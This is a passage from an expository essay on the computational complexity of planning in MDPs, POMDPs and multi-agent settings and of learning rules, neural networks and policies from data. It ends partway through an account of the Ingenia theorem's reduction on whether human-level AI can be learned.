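Much of the difficulty for the agents in the previous section came from having to learn what kind of world they were in. An agent that starts with a perfect model of its environment, including every probability, still has to work out what to do. AIXI's definition ignores the computation this takes. For agents that have to do the computation, the problem ranges from solvable in polynomial time to undecidable, depending on what the agent can see, how long it acts, whether other agents are involved, and how compactly the model describes the world.

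### Worlds the agent can see

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a table giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a table of rewards. The agent always sees the current state, which contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and planning means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. The corresponding decision problem is whether any policy achieves at least a given expected total reward.

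Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* uses the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ if there is not. With one action left, the agent should build. With two actions left and no moat, it should still build at once, because it succeeds with probability ¼ and otherwise gets a second try, for a total of ¼ + ¾ × ¼ = 7/16. If it digs first, its chance is only ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8.

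Backward induction starts from the last step and works backward, reusing the values it has already found. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, it calculates a million values, each an average over at most 1,000 next states, so a billion operations are enough. There are 10^100,000 possible policies, but it never has to compare them, because the best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there.

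Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning in a Markov decision process (MDP) is P-complete, whether the agent acts for a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon) or forever. Planning in an MDP therefore takes polynomial time, but dividing the work among many processors probably can't speed it up dramatically. If actions have no random effects, a parallel machine can solve the problem very fast.

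### Short descriptions of large worlds

These results count steps relative to the size of a table that lists every state, but few people would describe a world that way. The office robot in Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its world has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee, which makes 400 states. Twenty more yes-or-no features would add twenty lines to the description and expand the table about a millionfold, to over 400 million states.

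Classical planning uses short descriptions of this kind, with no chance or hidden information. In the STRIPS language, developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1971, a state is a list of true facts, and each action has preconditions and effects. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) showed that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. The facts can represent the contents of a computer's memory and the actions its elementary steps, so a small planning problem can describe a very long computation. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can search for a plan while storing little more than a few states at a time.

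The plan itself may be too long to write down. For example, suppose an agent faces a row of n switches, all off, and may turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is already on, which turns those switches off. The switches count in binary, so getting them all on takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty switches. Bylander's *Complexity Results for Planning* (1991) found that planning stays PSPACE-complete even when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. But if actions only ever make facts true, the agent needs each action at most once, so the plan is short and the problem is in NP.

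Adding chance to a compact description makes planning EXP-complete, as Littman and Goldsmith had found earlier. The agent needs an action for every situation that might arise, and calculating the value of one state may require the values of exponentially many others. If the agent can take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because a program can explore the tree of actions and outcomes one branch at a time, as it would to evaluate a quantified Boolean formula.

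Backward induction takes the same number of steps on the same 400 million states whether they are listed in a table or described by a page of rules, so the change of complexity class doesn't mean the world has become harder to plan in. The class changes because the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the length of the rules.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only signals of the state, and old signals may still tell it something. A policy therefore has to specify an action for every history of signals. Suppose there are two actions and two possible signals, and the agent acts five times. It makes its first choice with no signal, its second after one of two signals, its third after one of four pairs, and so on:

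1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points

With two options at each of 31 decision points, there are 2³¹ policies, about two billion. With ten actions in a row, there are 1,023 decision points and 2¹⁰²³ policies, about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

As with MDPs, the number of policies overstates the difficulty. The agent can summarise its history in a belief, which is the probability it gives to each state, and the best way to continue depends only on that belief and the number of steps left. Each step has four combinations of action and signal, so a planner looking ten steps ahead has to consider at most 1 + 4 + 16 + ... + 4⁹ = 349,525 beliefs, which is easy for any computer. But at fifty steps the sum is about 4 × 10²⁹, and a machine handling 10¹⁸ beliefs a second would need more than 13,000 years. The sum grows this large because every history in a POMDP may lead to a new belief, whereas different histories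 in an MDP lead back to the same few states.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the description of the POMDP. The problem is in PSPACE because polynomial memory is enough to explore the tree of beliefs one branch at a time. To prove that it is PSPACE-hard, they showed how to turn a quantified Boolean formula into a POMDP.

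1. The formula ends in a list of clauses that must all be true. The environment picks one of them at random and keeps the choice hidden.
2. The environment goes through the variables in order. Where the formula has "there is", the agent chooses the value. Where it has "for every", the environment flips a coin and shows the agent the result.
3. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the hidden clause has come out true, and 0 otherwise.

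If the formula is true, the agent can make every clause true whatever the coins show, so it is certain to get the reward. If the formula is false, every policy leaves some clause false for some coin flips, so the expected reward is below 1. Deciding whether the agent can achieve an expected reward of 1 therefore decides whether the formula is true. The environment needs only a few states for each pair of a clause and a variable, because its state records only the hidden clause, the next variable and whether the clause is true yet. The values chosen so far are recorded only in the agent's history.

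For the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", the agent sees the coin flip for x, chooses the opposite value for y, and always gets the reward. If "there is a y" comes first instead, the agent has to choose y before it sees x. Making y true always satisfies the first clause but satisfies the second only when x is false, so the expected reward is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. Making y false does no better. The best expected reward is therefore below 1, which shows that this version of the formula is false.

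The encoding works only because the clause is hidden from the agent, which therefore has to choose values that work for all the clauses at once. If the agent knew the clause, it could make y true when the clause is the first and false when it is the second, and collect the full reward even though the formula is false.

### Planning without a deadline

If the agent can act with no time limit, its beliefs can take infinitely many values. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that deciding whether a policy can reach a given score is then undecidable. Their proof relies on an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are in effect POMDPs without any signals, so a plan is a string of actions. By that theorem, no program can decide in general whether some string succeeds with more than a given probability. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*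 (Rote, 2024) shows that this remains true for one fixed automaton with 11 states, even when only the probabilities of the starting states vary.

A world with 11 states can pose an undecidable problem because a probability can have any number of digits. Let p be the probability that the world is in a certain state. One action may halve p, and another may halve it and add ½. In binary, the first action inserts a 0 directly after the point, and the second inserts a 1. A sequence of actions can thus write a text of any length into one number. One can then design an automaton in which each action adds to two texts at once, and the chance of success reaches the threshold only if the texts end up identical. Emil Post proved in 1946 that it is undecidable whether any sequence of such additions makes the two texts match.

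*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case where exact probabilities matter. An agent has two actions, "wait" and "commit". Waiting may move it to a second state, but it can't tell whether it has moved. Committing from the second state reaches the goal, while committing from the first makes the goal permanently unreachable. If each wait has a ½ chance of moving the agent, committing after ten waits succeeds with probability 1,023/1,024. By waiting longer, the agent can bring this probability as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1.

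For POMDPs in general, deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is EXP-complete. The answer depends only on which states are possible after each history, and n states have only 2ⁿ subsets. Whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 also depends on the values of the probabilities in the model, and is undecidable.

### Agents that see different things

Now suppose several agents share a goal but each sees only its own signals. They can agree on a joint policy in advance but must then act separately. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even with a horizon shorter than the number of states. So no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals NP. If EXP and NEXP differ, as most specialists believe, even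 exponential time is not always enough.

Two agents with two actions and two signals each, acting ten times, have about 8 × 10⁶¹⁵ joint policies. A single agent could avoid searching through all of its policies by working out the best continuation for one belief at a time. Two agents that see different signals have no shared belief. The first agent's best action depends on what the second is about to do, which depends on signals the first has not seen. The second agent's plan for those signals has to work well, on average, with everything the first may have seen and may do. A planner therefore can't choose the best action for one sequence of signals without also choosing the actions for the others.

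The proof uses the problem of tiling an N × N floor. The environment picks two positions on the floor at random and shows one to each agent, who names a tile for it. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same position, if they name tiles for neighbouring positions that may not lie side by side, or if either names the wrong tile for the corner whose tile is fixed. They can be sure of losing no points only if both answer from the same valid layout of the whole floor. The environment can be described briefly because the environment draws the positions digit by digit and stores little more than how they are related.

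If the agents could compare positions, they could pick two suitable tiles without a layout. The problem is hard because they are separated, and it stays hard even when their combined signals always reveal the exact state of the world. In that case, a single agent that received both sets of signals would face only an MDP.

### Players with different goals

When each agent has its own reward, there may be no joint policy that all of them prefer, so game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one if players may randomise. The difficulty is therefore in finding an equilibrium, since deciding whether one exists is trivial.

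In 1994, Papadimitriou defined a class called PPAD for such search problems. Its standard problem uses an enormous network of one-way roads, where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. Given a junction with a road out but none in, the task is to find another junction where a path begins or ends. One must exist, since the path from the given junction has to stop somewhere. A small program can list the neighbours of any junction, but following the path may take exponentially many steps.

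In the mid-2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for games with only two players. With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so the result concerns close approximations. Specialists believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which few expect. Games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss are much easier, because linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

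### Settling for a nearly optimal plan

Few users would mind a plan slightly worse than the best, but such plans can also be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that, for finite horizons, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any fixed fraction of the best possible reward, however small, unless P = PSPACE. The encoding of formulas as POMDPs does not show that near-optimal plans are hard to find, because an agent can earn ¾ of the maximum even when the formula is false. For compactly described MDPs, the paper proves that getting within a fixed amount of the optimum is EXP-hard, which rules out a fast algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption.

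With an infinite horizon, discounting makes it possible to approximate the best policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. Everything after the first hundred steps is then worth less than 0.0003 in total, so a planner can ignore it and solve a finite problem. Whether the best policy reaches an exact score is still undecidable, but a program can find a policy whose score is as close to the best as desired. Without discounting, even approximating the best probability of reaching a goal is undecidable.

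| Planning problem | Exact solution | Guaranteed near-optimal solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDP, every state listed | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| MDP, compact description | EXP-complete | EXP-hard |
| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Not in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE |
| POMDP, infinite horizon, discounting | Undecidable | Computable |
| POMDP, infinite horizon, reaching a goal | Undecidable | Undecidable |
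| Several agents, separate signals, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | NEXP-hard |
| Nash equilibrium, two players | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete for very small errors |

All of these are worst-case results, so they don't settle whether such hardness limits real agents. Lusena and colleagues point out that fast algorithms find close-to-optimal policies for many POMDPs, but that none can guarantee this for all of them.

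### Assumptions that make planning easier

Planning is easier when signals are informative. If each signal reveals the state, the POMDP is an MDP. If signals are noisy but each one gives the agent a lot of information, new signals soon outweigh old ones, and the agent loses little by planning from only the last few. With two actions and two signals, the last five steps have only 1,024 possible histories, however long the agent has been running. In 2022, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi showed that near-optimal planning takes about n^(log n) computational steps if any two different beliefs lead to noticeably different predictions about the next signal. That is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

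Limiting the agent's memory also makes planning easier, but it remains hard. Asadi and colleagues show that with a fixed amount of memory, deciding whether an agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 drops from undecidable to NP-complete. Deciding whether it can succeed with, say, 90% probability becomes equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem that lies somewhere between NP and PSPACE. For finite horizons, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best policy with a short description in a class called NP^PP, which also lies between NP and PSPACE. A program could guess the policy, but checking it means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many histories. A policy with little memory may also be much worse than the best one, though Lusena and colleagues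 mention a well-known test maze in which one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy.

If several agents can freely share everything they see at every step, they have a common belief again and the problem is no harder than a POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues describe an algorithm for agents that share only every K steps, and the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with K. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists an exact reduction to a single agent that helps explain this growth. An imaginary coordinator, who knows only what all the agents know, gives each agent a rule for acting on its private signals. The coordinator can plan with a single belief, but it has many rules to choose from at each step. If an agent has seen five private binary signals since the last exchange, its rule must cover 32 cases, so with two actions there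 are 2³², or more than four billion, possible rules.

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting agents communicate does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they examined if messages carry a penalty. The agents must also plan when a message is worth the penalty, and if the penalty is high enough, their problem is as hard as it was without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein had more success with agents that hardly affect each other. In one of their examples, two robots that can't see each other try to meet on a grid as soon as possible, and neither robot's movements or signals depend on what the other does. They found polynomial-time algorithms for some goal-directed problems with this kind of independence. If the rewards also separate, each agent has its own MDP, and the best joint policy is for each to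 solve its own and ignore the others.

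## What can be learned from data in feasible time?

The planners in the previous section started with a correct model of their world. An agent that has to build its model from data needs enough examples to tell good rules from bad ones, and enough computation to find a good rule. The number of examples needed is usually modest, but the computation can be infeasible even when the examples eliminate every bad rule and the right one would be quick to run.

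### How many examples are enough

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed the framework that researchers now call probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its usual form, the learner sees random examples with labels, such as pictures marked "dog" or "not dog". The labels follow an unknown rule f from a known class, and the examples come from an unknown probability distribution D. The learner must output a rule h that is quick to evaluate and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

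Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, where x comes from D

The error ε allows for rare cases that never turned up among the examples, and δ allows for an unlucky, unrepresentative sample. An algorithm PAC-learns a class if it succeeds for every rule in the class and every distribution. It is efficient if its running time, and so the number of examples it uses, is polynomial in the length of the inputs, the size of the rule, 1/ε and 1/δ. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

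Suppose the learner has a finite list H of candidate rules and picks any rule that fits all its examples. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). That is no more than δ if

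m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If each rule takes 10,000 bits to write down, |H| is 2^10,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6,931. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is about 694,000 examples. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds only about 900. The number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the rules, so even the class of all polynomial-size circuits requires only polynomially many examples.

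The bound assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits the data. A blind search would have to test about 2 × 10^3010 rules, which would take more than 10^2984 years on a machine that tested 10^18 rules a second.

Some classes can be learned by a much better method. A conjunction is a rule such as "x₁ and not x₄ and x₇". To learn one, the learner starts with a list of all conditions, "x₁", "not x₁", "x₂" and so on, and strikes out every condition that a positive example violates. With four variables, the positive example 1100 removes "not x₁", "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₄". With 100 variables there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions, but the bound requires only about 11,400 examples, and the learner needs only one pass through them.

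### Rules that no efficient learner can find

If P = NP, every reasonable class of short rules would have an efficient learner, which answers a question Valiant raised in 1984. Checking whether a rule fits a set of examples is quick, so deciding whether some 10,000-bit rule beginning with 0 fits them all is a problem in NP. If P = NP, a program could solve that problem efficiently to settle the first bit, then settle each later bit the same way, and have a complete rule after 10,000 questions. Any proof that such a class cannot be learned efficiently must therefore assume at least P ≠ NP.

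The best-known proofs assume more, namely that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers use one-way functions to build the keyed functions mentioned earlier, which are called a pseudorandom function family. A small circuit computes each function in the family, but no polynomial-time program can distinguish one with a random key from a truly random function, even if the program can query the function on any inputs it chooses.

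If an efficient learner for this family existed, one could give it access to an unknown function and test the rule it produces on fresh random inputs. The rule would be right about 99% of the time if the function belongs to the family, but only about half the time if the function is truly random, because its values on new inputs are coin flips. The learner would therefore distinguish the family from truly random functions, which would contradict its pseudorandomness. With 256-bit keys, the sample bound is only about 18,200 examples, so the obstacle is the computation needed to learn from them.

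Choosing its own inputs doesn't help a learner against pseudorandom functions, but it helps a great deal elsewhere. For example, a rule might depend on only three of 1,000 yes-or-no variables. If the learner gets random examples from an arbitrary distribution, no known method of finding those three is much faster than trying all 166 million triples. A learner that can experiment can start from two inputs with different labels. It changes half of the variables in which they differ, checks which half still contains a change of label, and repeats the process on that half. This isolates one relevant variable after about ten experiments.

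Michael Kearns and Valiant extended the cryptographic argument to much simpler rules by using public-key codes, which let anyone encrypt a message but only the key's owner decrypt it. An eavesdropper can make as many examples of decryption as she likes by encrypting her own messages, with the encrypted text as the input and the original message as the label. If decryption were efficiently learnable, she could break the code.

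In one such code, the encryption of x is the remainder of x³ after division by N, a product of two secret primes. Decrypting y means raising it to a secret power d and again taking the remainder, which requires a long chain of multiplications. Kearns and Valiant shortened the chain by adding the remainders of y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on to the input. Anyone can calculate these from y, so they reveal nothing new, but the decrypter now only has to multiply the powers whose exponents add up to d and take the remainder. For N = 5 × 11 = 55, the secret power is 27, and the message 2 encrypts to 8. The remainders of 8², 8⁴, 8⁸ and 8¹⁶ are 9, 26, 16 and 36. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the decrypter multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36, divides by 55, and gets the remainder 2.

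Very shallow circuits can do this. So if factoring is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn formulas of logarithmic depth. Similar assumptions rule out efficient learners for finite automata and for fixed-depth circuits of majority gates. A majority gate, which outputs the value that most of its inputs have, is a simple kind of artificial neuron.

### The form of the answer

The cryptographic results apply to learners that may output any fast program. A learner that must write its rule in a particular form can fail for a different reason. A three-term DNF formula, for example, is three conjunctions joined by "or", such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₃ and x₅) or x₇". Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in the 1980s that finding such a formula to fit given examples can be as hard as three-colouring a network, an NP-complete problem in which each point must be given one of three colours so that no line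 joins two points of the same colour.

The translation uses one variable for each point. Each point becomes a positive example in which only its own variable is false, and each line becomes a negative example in which only the variables of its two ends are false. Given a valid colouring, let the "red" term require the variables of all points that are not red to be true, and build the other two terms in the same way. The example for a red point satisfies the red term. The example for a line fails it, since at least one end of the line is not red, and fails the other two terms likewise. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples yields a valid colouring. An efficient learner that always answered with a three-term DNF formula would therefore solve the colouring problem, and none exists unless NP = RP. (RP contains the problems that a polynomial-time program with random bits can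 solve, with errors only on "yes" cases. Most specialists believe that it is smaller than NP.)

The difficulty disappears if the learner may answer in a richer form. A three-term DNF formula can be rewritten as a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause, such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₇", takes one condition from each of the three terms. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible clauses. The learner can treat each one as a new variable and strike out those that positive examples violate, as for conjunctions.

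Learning the lists of clauses takes more data. For 100 variables and 1% error, the sample bound is about 33,000 examples for three-term DNF formulas and about 91 million for the lists of clauses, though fewer may be enough in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) builds on trade-offs of this sort to derive computational lower bounds for learning from NP-hardness, with no cryptographic assumption, by limiting the learner's examples as well as its running time. For learners with a free choice of output and no such limit on examples, Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, think that a proof of hardness from standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP is unlikely without a dramatic breakthrough.

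### Parity, noise and gradient descent

A parity rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the variables in a hidden set are true. Each labelled example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which variables are in the set, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations in polynomial time.

This method fails when the labels contain random errors. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%. Solving the equations means adding them together, which also combines their errors, and the sum of 50 equations is right with a probability of only about 0.500007. A thousand examples are still enough to identify the hidden set among 100 variables if the learner can try all 2¹⁰⁰ sets, because with uniformly random inputs the true parity agrees with about 90% of the labels and every other parity with about half. But the fastest known algorithm takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for n variables, and most specialists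 believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Kearns's statistical-query model helps explain why noise is so damaging here. A statistical-query learner specifies a property, such as "the label is 1 and x₃ is true", and receives the property's frequency to within a tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Kearns proved that any class that can be learned efficiently this way can also be learned efficiently from examples with random label errors. Servedio notes that most known PAC algorithms have a statistical-query version.

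No efficient algorithm can learn parity from uniformly random inputs if it can only query how often a property holds among labelled examples and receive answers accurate to within a tolerance τ. The proof needs no unproved assumption. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so for any one property, at most 1/τ² parities can move its frequency by more than τ from its value under coin-flip labels. The learner may therefore receive that uninformative value every time, and each answer rules out at most 1/τ² parities. With a tolerance of 0.001 and 100 variables, working through all the parities takes about 10²⁴ queries.

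Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts their weights in the direction that most reduces average error. This direction is an average over the examples, so if it is calculated with limited precision, gradient descent is a statistical-query method and fails on parity. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each adjustment from one example or a small batch. Daniely and Vardi point out that the statistical-query model does not cover methods that examine examples individually. Each example contains an exact equation about the hidden set, which averaging destroys. The theorem is a warning about rules in which every simple statistic is uninformative, but it does not prove that the training methods in use must fail on them.

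### Small neural networks

A single artificial neuron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Efficient algorithms can learn such a rule from correct labels, and even from labels with random errors. But under an assumption about random systems of parity equations, no efficient learner can in general do noticeably better than random guessing when the errors can follow any pattern, even if some neuron would label 99% of the examples correctly.

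Learning a network with a hidden layer can be hard even when every label is correct, and random weights may not make it easy. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) tests one possible explanation for the success of real networks, which is that their weights look fairly random, whereas the hard cases need carefully chosen weights. It considers networks with one hidden layer whose weights come from a normal or other common distribution, and assumes that no efficient program can distinguish satisfiable formulas from random ones with many clauses, which are almost always unsatisfiable. Under this assumption, no efficient learner succeeds on most of these networks for every distribution of inputs, so no property that at least 90% of the random networks share can be enough to make networks learnable. However, the theorem lets an adversary choose the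 inputs after looking at the weights.

A 2021 paper instead fixes the input distribution and lets an adversary choose the weights. It shows that three-layer networks are hard to learn even when the inputs follow the standard normal distribution. The proof's main assumption is that there is a generator that stretches a random string into a much longer one that looks random to every efficient program, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

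*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) studies networks with normally distributed inputs and adversarially chosen weights that are then perturbed slightly at random. Efficient algorithms exist for two-layer networks here, but the paper proves, under the same kind of assumption, that three-layer networks remain hard to learn despite the perturbation. A network whose weights come entirely from training on real data might still be easy to learn, because nobody has chosen its weights to hide a code.

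### Learning by acting

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Its world is modelled as a Markov decision process, but the agent is not given the table of transition probabilities and rewards, and there may be far too many states to visit. Theorists often assume that the best achievable reward from each state is a weighted sum of d known features of that state, and that the same holds for each action. Under this assumption, some algorithms need a number of samples polynomial in d, regardless of the number of states.

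*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proved that under these assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm finds a good policy unless NP = RP. This holds even if the agent has only two actions and neither has random effects. The proof turns a formula with at most one satisfying assignment into a world for the agent to explore.

1. Each state is an assignment of true and false to the formula's variables.
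2. In each state, the agent faces a clause that the assignment fails to satisfy, and picks one of the clause's three variables to flip. (A small change to the construction reduces the three actions to two.)
3. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the satisfying assignment. If time runs out first, its expected reward is so small that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly see only zeros.

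At least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to the solution, because the solution satisfies the clause and the current assignment does not. But the agent can't tell which one, and finding a good policy amounts to solving the formula.

An agent with unlimited computing power could learn from few samples, since the learning model lets it ask about any state. It would repeatedly pick an assignment that satisfies every clause it has seen so far. Each assignment either solves the formula or reveals a new clause, so a formula with 400 clauses takes at most about 400 attempts. But each attempt requires solving a satisfiability problem.

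*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result to a lower bound exponential in the number of features and the length of the task, under the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even for programs that use random bits. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, fitting a weighted sum of features to labelled data takes relatively few samples and little computation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises treating sample bounds as targets and assessing the computation separately. With neural networks, the fitting step is often practical but has no worst-case guarantee.

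### Structure in the data

The usual reply to these results is that their hard cases are artificial and that natural data has structure a learner can use. The cases used in the proofs are clearly artificial. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the barrier in a similar theorem, based on lattice cryptography, applies to a particular hard distribution and does not show that practical networks are unlearnable.

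Learning can be faster when the inputs follow a simple distribution. For DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, the best known running time is exponential in roughly the cube root of n when the distribution is arbitrary, but falls to about n^(log n) when the inputs are uniformly random. On uniformly random inputs, a conjunction of 40 conditions is true only about once in a trillion inputs, so the learner can ignore long terms. But pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs, so the rule being learned must also have helpful structure.

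Recent theorems identify structure of this kind. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers data with many labels per example, where the simplest labels are simple functions of the input and each higher label is a simple function of lower ones. A picture might have labels for "fur", "ears" and "dog". Daniely proves that stochastic gradient descent, applied layer by layer, efficiently trains a common type of deep network on such data without being given the hierarchy. Some of these labeling rules need a number of layers polynomial in the size of the problem, while earlier guarantees covered only rules that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

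In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, a deep convolutional network (a design common in image recognition) can efficiently learn data generated by a random grammar. In this grammar, each symbol expands into several simpler ones, level by level. The network is trained only on inputs and their final labels. The proof requires the final label to give each layer a clear signal about the features it should detect. Parity on random inputs provides no such signal, because any incomplete part of the hidden set is statistically unrelated to the label.

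A teacher can supply the missing signal by showing intermediate steps. If each parity example also lists the running total after every variable, the learner only has to learn a series of easy steps. Valiant suggested in 1984 that a teacher of complicated concepts would have to "identify, name, and sequence these intermediate concepts in the manner of a programmer". Language models often work through such steps in a chain of thought, the text they write before an answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies simple models that produce their output one step at a time. Learning such a model from questions and final answers alone is as hard as breaking a code, but examples of the steps can make it easy if all the examples come from the same source.

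Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind current language models, learns by gradient descent to track an object through a series of shuffles. The result assumes that the training examples show where the object is after each shuffle. At first, the transformer can handle only series a constant factor longer than those in its training data. Each round of training on its own solutions then doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum length in the model.

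These theorems prove that deep networks can be trained efficiently when the data has certain kinds of structure. Nobody has proved that photographs, human writing or human behaviour have that structure, and the evidence that they do is mainly that networks trained on them succeed. A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data depends on what it assumes about the structure of that data.

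## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contains the most explicit claim to such a proof. They argue that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and they call their result, which concerns building such a system by machine learning, the Ingenia theorem. They dispute the claim that current methods will inevitably and soon lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with as wide a range of problems as a person can. The theorem holds under a standard assumption, but it is about learning in general and does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

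### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr. Ingenia has records of what people do. Each record pairs a situation s, written as an n-bit string, with a behaviour b, written as an m-bit string. The pairs come from a distribution D, which Dr. Ingenia can sample. B is the set of all 2^m possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s.

- Given: an integer K and a way of sampling from D.
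- Task: find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random samples, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where s comes from D

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and K is the memory available for the program. The functions δ and ε need only stay above 1/n^d, for some fixed d, once n is large.

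This standard is very low. Suppose 8 out of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so that choosing at random succeeds 0.78% of the time. With n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 1/n, an algorithm only has to behave like a human 0.88% of the time, and the learning method only has to find such an algorithm in one attempt out of a thousand.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the engineer's task easy, because a proof that an easy version is intractable also covers harder versions. The engineer gets data without errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real developers scrape much of their data from the internet without its context. The engineer may also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper assumes that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. The difficulty lies in finding that program, which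 may even run in polynomial time.

### The reduction

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which comes from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara. The input is an integer k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right y for x.
2. No program of length at most k, however slow, gives the right y with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

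The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. For n = 10,000 and c = ½, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Hirahara proved that distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, even though they are so far apart.

Now suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. It could then be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours, so the chance level is ½.
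2. Run M many times and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test each program on fresh samples and keep the one with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than ½, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

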